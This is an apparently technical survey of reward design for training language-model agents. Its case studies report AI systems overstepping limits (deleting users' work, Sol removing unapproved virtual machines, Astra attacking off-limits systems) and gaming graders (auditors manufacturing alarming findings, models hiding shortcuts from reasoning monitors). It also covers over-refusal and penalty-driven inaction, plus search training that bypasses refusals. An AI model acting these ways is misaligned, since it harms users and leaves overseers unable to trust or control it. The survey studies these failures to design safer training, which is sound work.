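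Training raised the average reward of Granite 3.3, a 2-billion-parameter model, from 3.68 to 5.15 on held-out prompts. The judge's score, which has a weight of 1.0 in the reward, rose from 0.71 to 0.90, or 13% of the gain. For a smaller Qwen model that could hardly produce the format at first, the share was 4%. Most of the reward gain in these models therefore came from learning the format. The judge used in training also scored the replies before and after it, so the scores can't show whether the content improved or was only more to this judge's liking.

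El Hamraoui and colleagues also tested recovery on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The untrained Granite model recovered nothing, while the trained one brought the agent's task-completion score to 27.5%, compared with 35.3% when no drift occurred. This is good evidence that the training worked. But the paper doesn't test a version without the judge, and because each reply feeds into the next step, reliable formatting alone could explain much of the improvement.

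The judge's score on deciding whether a change was reversible rose only from 0.72 to 0.78. The answer depends on whether the application offers a way to undo the change, which a general judge may not know. El Hamraoui and colleagues suggest comparing the answer with the application's documentation and replaying the final decision in the simulator, both of which would replace part of the judgement with a check.

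### Blending a verifier with a reward model

In the drift composite, the rules and the judge score different things. In other designs a rule and an evaluator both score correctness, and the developer has to decide how far to trust each. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured the problem on 250 mathematics problems that are hard to mark automatically, many because their answers come in awkward formats. Three models answered each problem, and the researchers compared several ways of marking the 750 answers:

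| Marking method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule (math_reward) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Rule from the Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Rule from the verl training toolkit | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| LLM trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
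| Reward model, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The reward model accepts most correct answers but also nearly half of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 doesn't solve this, because the model still accepts 18% of the wrong answers and accepts fewer correct ones than the best rule does.

Their method, HERO, lets the rule decide which range an answer's reward falls in and the reward model decide where in that range. Let $s$ be the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among the answers in the group that got the same verdict from the rule. Then

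$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

When α and β are both 0.1, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted answers receive rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. No rejected answer can outscore an accepted one as long as α + β is below 1.

On hard-to-verify problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.3 after training with HERO, compared with 57.1 after training with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Tao and colleagues report that mixing the two scores without the separate ranges tended to make training unstable. A better rule might have closed part of the 9-point gap between HERO and the rule alone, because the rule-only runs appear to have used the Math-Verify library, which accepts only 39% of correct answers in the table above.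 The experiments cover single answers to mathematics problems, not agents with tools.

Under GRPO, the separate ranges protect less than they seem to. If the rule rejects all four answers in a group and the reward model scores them 6, 3, 2 and 1, the advantages are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. The reward model alone would produce the same advantages, and shrinking α from 0.1 to 0.01 doesn't change them. So when the rule gives every answer in a group the same verdict, HERO amounts to training on the reward model. This helps if the reward model gives its highest score to a correct answer that the rule wrongly rejected, but hurts if it prefers a fluent wrong answer.

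To learn more from difficult prompts, HERO also multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel this factor, so it only has an effect if the training code applies it after the division or doesn't divide at all.

### Noise and gaming

Evaluators also give different scores to equally good rollouts. Suppose a judge scores four equally good rollouts 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Normalisation magnifies the difference, as it does with a small penalty, and gives the last rollout an advantage of −1.73. HERO's rescaling has a similar effect, since it stretches even a tiny spread in scores across the whole range.

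Random errors in the judge's scores partly average out over many groups, and they mainly make training slower and less stable. Averaging several judge calls reduces these errors, as does rounding scores so that near-equal rollouts tie. El Hamraoui and colleagues store each score so that identical replies always get the same one, but a stored score can still be wrong.

A judge's consistent preference for some surface feature is worse, because it pushes every update in the same direction. In a mild example, the drift-recovery model's reasoning grew longer during training because the judge gave fuller explanations higher scores. The model's total-length score fell from 0.14 to 0.08, even though the composite rewarded short replies. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that a model could go on to learn wordy, plausible reasoning that is no better grounded in the facts.

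*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on its own ratings, using scoring instructions that contained no criteria. The model answered questions, mostly about itself, then rated each answer from 0 to 9, and that rating was the answer's reward. By the end of training, the 60 runs produced very different kinds of text, including human-like claims of feelings and strings of hyphenated nonsense. In one run, the model described its own output as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". This was a toy project in which a small model judged itself, so it is weak evidence of how easily a strong, separate judge would accept such text.

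Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found reward gaming in a more realistic setting. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. One reward scored how concerning the findings were. Another was a pass-or-fail score for audits of models whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. The auditor gamed both, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

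Pairwise judging worked better. The judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, which probably made an alarming tone less of an advantage, since both investigations could adopt it. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to hide, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When such models made up half of the training batch, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The skill carried over to harder targets whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning.

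No simple rule can recognise a good investigation, but a small model learned to conduct one through a carefully designed comparison. This is probably the best argument for evaluators in these studies. Rubrics can also help by giving the judge something definite to check. For example, the drift-recovery rubrics require every application in an answer to match at least one recorded change, so a reply that merely sounds competent is less likely to score well.

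A rule can also block one way of gaming a judge. The easiest way for a model to make its plan follow from its analysis is to put the whole solution in the analysis. Wang and Zhang therefore subtract a penalty when simple text checks find signs of calculation in the analysis. They had used the same checks to filter the demonstrations for the first stage of training.

*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the reasoning behind a tool call by its effect on a second model, not by asking a model to rate it. The second model is given the reasoning, and the score is how much more often it then makes the correct call. Reasoning that sounds impressive but is empty should earn nothing under this test, although the test requires several extra samples per rollout. The full reward adds a score for how well the reasoning about each parameter matches a reference, and weights correctness at 3 so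 that these softer terms don't dominate. On a tool-use benchmark, a Llama model trained with the full reward scored 8 points higher than with an exact-match reward alone. Two Qwen models scored 1 to 1.5 points higher, and the smallest model scored 2.3 points lower.

Some developers use a judge only as a monitor for cheating, and subtract a penalty from the reward when it flags a rollout. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that this also reinforces any cheating the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may miss much more later. Their alternative confines what the model learns from flagged rollouts to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In tests on small models with simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including some that the monitors could not detect.

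### A judge in place of a rule

Li and Shi tested whether a learned judge could replace a written rule. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter agent on simulated consumer-service tasks that it almost always failed, with a penalty for breaking procedural rules. In one version, a program detected the violations, and in another, the agent's own model acted as a critic and flagged them. The critic caught every violation that the program did, and 94% of its flags were correct.

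| Source of the penalty | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic that changes with the agent | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |

Since the frozen critic did no better, Li and Shi blame the 6% of flags that were wrong. This is plausible because when every rollout in a group fails and none breaks a rule, one false flag creates the only difference in reward, so training discourages a rollout that broke no rule. They did not test this explanation directly, which they could have done by adding the same share of false flags to the program's output.

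The size of the gap is also uncertain, though the critics fail more consistently than the program succeeds. Each row covers three runs, and a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47 is consistent with one fully successful run and two complete failures. The violations vary almost as much.

The critic was more useful for finding problems than for training. On airline customer-service tasks, many failures came from misunderstanding what the customer wanted, which no written rule covered. For finished conversations that broke none of the rules, the critic predicted failure with an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for rules about the airline's policies. But when Li and Shi used the critic as the training reward, the agent's score stayed near zero for 20 iterations, while training on the outcome alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. Even with the rules in its prompt, the critic also missed almost every violation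 that could only be detected by keeping track of earlier steps, such as overwriting a file that the agent had never read.

All of these critics used the same model as the agent, so a stronger judge might still work. But the results suggest that good accuracy on finished rollouts is not enough to show that a judge will work as a reward. Where a developer can write a rule for the forbidden act, the rule looks safer.

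### Policies that learn what their grader wants

So far the policy has only had to find high-scoring outputs by chance, but a capable model can also reason about how its grader will score them. The grader is the process that scores the model's output, and can be a judge, a reward model or a set of tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Co-author Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model that leaves the tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch any cheating is reward-seeking, but it isn't hacking.

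Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, and compared their behaviour. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The researchers used fine-tuning rather than the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

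They applied this to checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

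The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, so the model's honesty in this task depended heavily on what it expected to score well. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed style preferences also tended to influence the model more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. The influence of other authorities changed little.

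The study did not compare judges with tests, so its results don't show that judges cause more reward-seeking than tests do. They do show a limit on what any evaluator can correct. GRPO cannot favor one rollout over another with the same score, even if one earned it because the model tried to do the task well and the other because the model worked out what the grader would reward.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, since the models and their training differ.

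*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick for one kind of coding task is reinforced only on those tasks, and less often as other tasks replace them, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if training was varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

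The o3 measurements fit the hypothesis about varied training but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later points in a single run. A test would compare runs that use the same compute but different numbers of environments.

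## Penalties for destructive actions

Suppose a coding agent runs out of disk space while fixing a bug, so it deletes a large directory that happens to hold a colleague's only copy of some results, then finishes the fix. The hidden test doesn't open that directory, so the attempt scores 1, the same as if the agent had deleted nothing. Dropping a database wouldn't change the score either, unless the test queries it.

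If deleting things helps the agent get past obstacles, attempts with deletions will pass more often, and training will make deletions more common. A rule against such deletions is what Li and Shi call outcome-neutral, meaning that keeping or breaking it doesn't decide whether the task succeeds. They were writing about agents that make phone calls for customers. Such an agent may settle a billing dispute faster by phoning outside business hours or skipping a bank's authentication step, so rewarding settled disputes encourages these violations.

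A developer could extend the final check, for example by comparing the whole file system with a snapshot from before the run. This would detect the missing directory but not an unwanted phone call, which leaves no trace in the container. The lower final score would also penalize every command in the attempt, not only the deletion.

Li and Shi instead check each action as the agent takes it. They argue that agent environments are much better at detecting bad actions than at confirming good ones. A program can easily detect a command that drops a database, but it usually can't determine whether opening one source file instead of another brings the agent closer to a fix.

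### A rule that checks each action

The checker is ordinary code with no learned parts. At step $t$ it looks at the state $s_t$ just before the action, such as the list of files the agent has read so far, and at the action $a_t$ itself. It then returns

$$c_t = -\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[a_t \text{ breaks a rule in } s_t] + \beta\,\mathbb{1}[a_t \text{ meets an open obligation in } s_t]$$

Suppose the agent must read a file before overwriting it. If it writes to a settings file it hasn't read, the tokens of the write command receive −λ, the action penalty. If it reads the file first, the tokens of the read command receive +β, the fulfilment credit, and the later write receives no penalty. The training code normalises these per-action rewards and the outcome reward separately before combining them, so that the occasional penalty still influences training.

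The checker needs the state because the same command can be harmless or destructive. Deleting a folder is routine cleanup if the agent created it for a build a minute ago, but it may destroy someone's work if the folder was already there. A rule that matches only the text of the command gives both deletions the same result.

The penalty makes the forbidden command less likely, but the probability it loses can go to any other output, including another bad one. The fulfilment credit gives the policy a specific alternative. The credit works only if the policy sometimes tries that alternative, as the task with the protected file showed. Li and Shi therefore start training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Once the policy complies almost all the time, they phase out the penalties and credits. When they kept both in place in the chained file operations, the policy's rollouts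 gradually became long and over-careful.

The first tests of the full recipe used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained on the outcome alone learned the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full recipe broke no rules in nearly all episodes, and their task success stayed high, across models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They took about as many actions as before. Versions that had the penalty but lacked the credit and the demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded at the tasks and followed the rules.

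Writing the rules by hand could be a lot of work for an agent with many tools. Li and Shi tested a shortcut on the chained file operations. They tagged each tool by whether it observes, changes, verifies or finishes something, and derived three general rules from the tags and the environment's error codes. Agents learned about as fast with these as with the hand-written rules, but the test didn't measure how much harm the general rules prevented. Tags alone also can't express a rule such as not phoning before 9 a.m.

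### The shell test

The most realistic test of the penalty used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real shell commands into a container built for each task. The rules flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree by force or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, five times with the penalty and five times on the outcome alone:

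| | With the harm penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |

Violations fell by a factor of 5.6, and every run with the penalty had fewer violations than any run without it. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop did not come from giving up. The number of violations per productive action fell even more, from roughly 0.9 to 0.05.

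It's less clear that the penalty didn't reduce task success. The two success rates are within one standard deviation of each other, but both are very low. With five runs each and this much variation, the data are consistent with no effect, but also with a drop of ten percentage points, which would be most of the agent's success rate. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the penalty on a model that can do the tasks.

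The violation count also covers only what the rules flagged. The researchers measured productive actions and task success, but not damage by other means. An agent that has learned not to delete a directory by force could overwrite its files with empty ones, move them somewhere the system clears at restart, or run a short script that deletes them. If the rules missed such a command, the count would fall while the damage continued. Nothing suggests that the agent did this, and a 4-billion-parameter model that rarely solves a task may not be able to find such workarounds. A stronger agent might, particularly if the deletion helps it pass the test. Comparing each container with a snapshot from before the run would show whether files had been lost or altered, and this check could stay out of the reward so that the agent never trains against it.

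### The inaction trap

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The inaction trap is the collapse in which a policy learns to avoid penalties this way, and a short calculation shows how easily it can happen. Suppose the reward is a plain sum: 1 for success, minus λ for each violation. An agent that stops immediately scores 0. An agent that attempts the task succeeds with probability $p$ and commits $v$ violations on average, so its expected score is $p - \lambda v$. Attempting the task beats idling only if

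$$\lambda v < p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda < \frac{p}{v}$$

For the outcome-only agent in the shell test, the limit is 0.122 / 3.71, or about 0.03 per violation. With a reward of 1 for success, even a penalty of 0.05 would make the average attempt worth −0.06, so the agent would do better by stopping immediately.

The limit on the penalty rises as the agent improves. For the penalised agent, the limit is the success rate divided by the violation count, 0.097 / 0.66, or about 0.15. A penalty that would be safe at the end of training can therefore be far too large at the start, when the agent fails most often and breaks the most rules.

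Fulfilment credits also raise the limit on $\lambda$. If the average attempt earns three credits of 0.05, attempting the task has positive expected reward as long as $\lambda v$ is below $p + 0.15$, which raises the outcome-only agent's limit from 0.03 to 0.07. But the credits would then add more to this agent's expected reward than its 12% chance of success does, so it might learn to collect credits and neglect the task.

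Staying under the limit is not enough under standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty in a group where every attempt fails. Suppose three of four attempts try the task and commit 4, 3 and 4 violations, while the fourth stops immediately. With a penalty of 0.01, well under the limit, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Violations | Advantage if all fail | Advantage if the first succeeds |
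|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | −0.76 | 1.73 |
| Second | 3 | −0.15 | −0.59 |
| Third | 4 | −0.76 | −0.62 |
| Idle | 0 | 1.68 | −0.52 |

When each real attempt has a 12.2% chance of success, all three fail in 68% of such groups. Averaged over all results, the idle attempt has an advantage of about 0.95, so training makes idling more likely even though attempting the task has the higher expected reward. If the training code subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the idle attempt has an advantage of 0.03 when all three real attempts fail and −0.22 when one succeeds. Its average advantage is then negative, and the limit works as intended.

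Once every attempt in a group idles, all the rewards are 0 and the policy gets no signal that could lead it back to acting, so the collapse tends to be permanent.

### What happened when penalties dominated

Li and Shi observed such a collapse while training a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems. They compared five kinds of reward, with three runs of each. One was a pure penalty, which subtracted points for each proof step that produced an error and gave no reward for finishing the proof. All three runs with this reward collapsed to a success rate of essentially zero, since a model that attempts no steps makes no errors. When they added a credit to the penalty, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third reached a perfect success rate. All nine runs without a penalty avoided collapse, including those with a crude credit for any valid step.

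The collapse under a pure penalty matches the calculation's prediction, because without an outcome reward the agent gains nothing by acting. This confirms that training reliably finds the idle solution when one is available. It doesn't show how large a penalty can safely be when the agent is also rewarded for success.

Penalising errors discourages a theorem prover from searching, because trying steps that fail is a normal part of finding a proof. A coding agent rarely needs to wipe a directory to fix a bug, so a penalty for doing that leaves most useful actions untouched. This difference is probably one reason why the shell agent became more active under its penalty and the theorem prover stopped.

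Li and Shi recommend penalising specific bad acts, never a lack of progress. If every unproductive step is penalised, the agent can most easily avoid the penalty by taking no steps at all. They also recommend keeping the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act, and pairing every penalty with a credit for a compliant act that the agent can reach.

### Rules that don't fit the task

A well-defined rule can still do harm if it has little to do with what the task requires. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Li and Shi tried the kind of general rules that had worked for file operations, such as confirming before making a change. The agent had to change bookings to succeed, but each change risked a penalty, so within a few training iterations it stopped attempting the risky calls.

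Rules taken from the airline's own procedures did not have this effect. One required the agent to fetch the customer's details and look up the reservation before changing it. A correct change needs both steps anyway, so rewarding them moved the agent toward finishing the task. The researchers also phased these rules out early.

Another set of rules covered the content of the airline's policy, such as not modifying a basic-economy ticket and not charging a payment method missing from the customer's profile. With these rules, the average training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 over 20 iterations, compared with a rise from 0.09 to 0.50 for outcome-only training. The best iterations with these rules nearly matched the best outcome-only iterations, but neither set of airline rules beat outcome-only training on average.

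Unlike the shell test, this experiment used a task that the agent could learn, and the penalties seem to have slowed its learning. The agent could learn from the rules which changes were allowed, but not which of those changes the customer wanted, which was the harder part of the task. Whether slower learning is acceptable depends on the rule. An airline may well accept fewer completed requests in return for an agent that never charges the wrong card, but a comparison of average reward doesn't measure that benefit.

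### Several penalties at once

Developers often add penalties one at a time as they notice problems, and each new one looks small. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, ran into trouble this way while training a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts. The model was not an agent and there was nothing to destroy, but the reward had the same structure as an outcome score with action penalties. A post earned between about 0.1 and 0.8 for resembling posts that had done well with real readers. It lost points for faults:

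| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Echoing the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Too little diversity | 0.1 |
| Repeating phrases | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Repetitive patterns | 0.2 |
| Empty response | 0.2 |

A post with several faults could lose more than a good post earned. The model stopped trying to write well and instead repeated familiar text, at first the prompt and then its own system instructions. Repetition was penalised too, but Krishnan and Evans concluded that the model had come to treat it as the safest option, because anything more creative risked several penalties at once. A policy in the inaction trap settles on whatever behaviour has the lowest expected penalty, so it may keep producing text rather than fall silent.

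An earlier run had converged on a single template, the article's title followed by a link. By about step 100, all eight responses in a batch were identical and earned identical rewards. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model had learned that identical responses were safe because they produce no gradient. A zero gradient can explain why the model kept using the template, but it more likely adopted the template in the first place because it earned a moderate score without penalties.

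The paper describes cutting the penalties by 60 to 75% and recommends that the largest possible total should not exceed half of a typical positive reward. This is a sensible warning but a poor guide to exact values, because the paper gives 0.85 both as the total that did the damage and as the total after a reduction from 2.8, and 0.85 is more than any typical positive reward in the study. Calculating $p/v$ is a better starting point because it uses the agent's own success and violation rates, which a developer can measure before training.

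### Training Codex to leave a user's edits alone

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is the best-documented case of a company training a widely used model against destructive actions. OpenAI found that Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. For example, an agent that finds an unexpected change may reset the repository to its last commit, which discards the user's work. Tests for the original task would not detect the loss, and might be easier to pass afterwards.

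OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the remedy. In reinforcement learning, another model played a user and made conflicting edits during the agent's rollouts. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI trained the next two Codex models the same way, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

The simulated user matters as much as the reward. In an ordinary training container, only the agent edits the files, so it never faces the situation in which it tends to do damage, and a rule about users' edits would never apply.

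OpenAI describes this as positive reinforcement, but under GRPO it would have the same effect as a penalty. Giving a reward of $b$ for not reverting is equivalent to giving every attempt $b$ and subtracting $b$ from those that revert, and subtracting the group's mean removes the constant. This holds as long as the simulated user interferes in every attempt in the group. The risk of inaction is also the same, because an agent that does nothing never reverts an edit. Li and Shi's fulfilment credit differs here because the agent has to perform a particular action to earn it.

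To check whether the training worked, OpenAI built a test of how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, gives the progression up to GPT-5.3-Codex as 66%, 76% and 88%, and points out that GPT-5.3-Codex still fails to avoid a destructive action in 12% of cases.

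The reward probably caused some of this rise, but the scores don't show how much. OpenAI compared successive models rather than the same model with and without the simulated user, and the later models were more capable in general. The score rose by 4 points from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex, apparently before OpenAI introduced the simulated user, and by only another 5 from there to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also changed the instructions in its command-line tool so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. Some of the jump to 0.88 may come from those instructions, if the test included them.

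### From cautious prompts to training

That possibility became more important in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company had tested and deployed earlier models with additional prompting to keep them from overwriting data. For the GPT-5.6 family, it trained the models to avoid overwriting without extra cautious prompts, because it also wanted them to work more independently. The card gives two scores. One counts how often the model avoided overwriting the user's changes, and the other how often it did so and also completed the task:

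| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol, the largest of the three new models, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 at avoiding damage (0.83 against 0.88), which means that failures rose from 12% to 17% of cases. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, calls this a scary place for performance to go backwards, but approves of the decision to build the protection into the model. If GPT-5.5 had its cautious prompts during this test, as OpenAI's description suggests, then training alone recovered most, but not all, of what training and prompting had achieved together.

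The combined score is more useful for reward design because an agent can't raise it by doing nothing. In runs that left the user's changes intact, GPT-5.5 completed the task only half the time and Sol 53% of the time. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't mean that the models were avoiding work, but the avoidance score alone could not have ruled that out.

In a second measurement, which gave more cause for concern, OpenAI replayed real internal coding sessions, let each model continue from the same point, and had a monitor rate the result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although both rates were low. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of Sol.

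In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them under the names given, it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost.

A rule could catch this act fairly easily by comparing the machine in the deletion command with the ones the user had named. A fixed list of forbidden commands would miss it, because the user had approved deleting virtual machines and only the targets were wrong. A checker therefore needs access to the state, including what the user has said.

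OpenAI attributes the behaviour to Sol's eagerness to finish tasks and its habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort contributed, and found the problem more pronounced when the system prompt stressed persistence. A reward for finishing tasks would probably favour such persistence, but OpenAI did not trace the behaviour to a particular part of Sol's reward. It advised users to supervise the agent, especially on long tasks, and made reducing the behaviour a major focus of research for later models.

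### GPT-6 Astra

The next flagship model did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or accounts, where each task could still be done safely. The tests ran with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions in the prompt about when the model must ask the user for approval:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
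|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Including the written policy in the prompt reduced Sol's rate of destructive actions to zero, so training added no measurable benefit on that measure when the policy was present. For misaligned outcomes overall, Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it. Training therefore seems most valuable when a developer forgets to include such a policy or can't anticipate every case, and it works well alongside a written policy.

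OpenAI also reran the replay of internal coding sessions, using 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a difference much too large to be due to chance. But Astra received more flags than Sol in sessions where the model searched for login credentials.

OpenAI says that Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in any task. To test whether this carried over to new situations, it gave Astra and another model, Sol, extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in a nearby system outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not built training tasks to imitate this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra learned more than a list of forbidden acts.

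However, the penalties were only one of many changes. OpenAI describes improvements at every stage, from the choice of pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning, and did not measure their effects separately. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of replayed sessions compared with 2.8%. This doesn't explain the improvement in the replays, because Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags in sessions where neither model mentioned a test.

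The UK's AI Security Institute found harmful behavior that the training had not removed. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When an added instruction ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. This drop suggests that Astra respects stated boundaries much more reliably than ones it has to infer. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it's unclear whether it would behave the same way on a real network.

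### Penalising the reasoning instead of the act

Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often reveals a bad action in advance. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect destructive actions from the reasoning alone. The monitor did much better on Sol than on GPT-5.5 because Sol more often described the deletions it was planning. One natural way to apply the penalty is to use such a monitor and subtract points whenever the reasoning contains a plan to do something forbidden.

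A policy can avoid a penalty for planning a destructive action in its reasoning either by no longer planning the action or by taking it without writing the plan down. The second option also keeps any advantage the action brings. If the penalty is applied to the reasoning tokens, the update directly lowers the probability of writing the plan but only indirectly affects the probability of issuing the destructive command later.

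Google described an accidental experiment of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

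The shortcuts were not necessarily destructive, and a single accidental run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Still, the result is what one would expect when an agent can carry out the harmful act without writing the penalised text. A rule that checks the command avoids this problem, because the agent can't delete a directory without issuing some command that deletes it. Less reasoning about bad behaviour can also have other causes. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. Google cites its own run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

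## Penalties for harmful requests and outputs, and the cost in refusals

When the harm lies in what a user asks or what the agent says, a classifier or judge usually has to identify it, because a program can't easily tell whether someone asking how to pick a lock is a locksmith or a burglar. Mistakes by the classifier or judge then become part of the reward. An agent can also avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request, which is another version of the inaction trap. A safety score therefore means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is how often the agent declines harmless requests.

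### Losing safety on harmless tasks

An agent can become less safe even if its training tasks contain nothing harmful. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search engine, mainly rewarding correct answers. During instruction tuning, an earlier stage of training, the models had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

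The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests after reinforcement learning, compared with 91.8 before. When asked about laundering money, the trained model declined and searched for the consequences of money laundering. The researchers then forced both versions to begin their response with a search. The original instruction-tuned model searched for something safe and stopped, while the trained model ran three searches on how to launder money.

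Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to rewarding correct answers. A search query that closely repeats the question tends to find the answer, so training reinforces repeating the question, and the model then does the same with harmful questions. The model had learned to refuse first and then search for something safer, so searching before refusing bypasses this protection.

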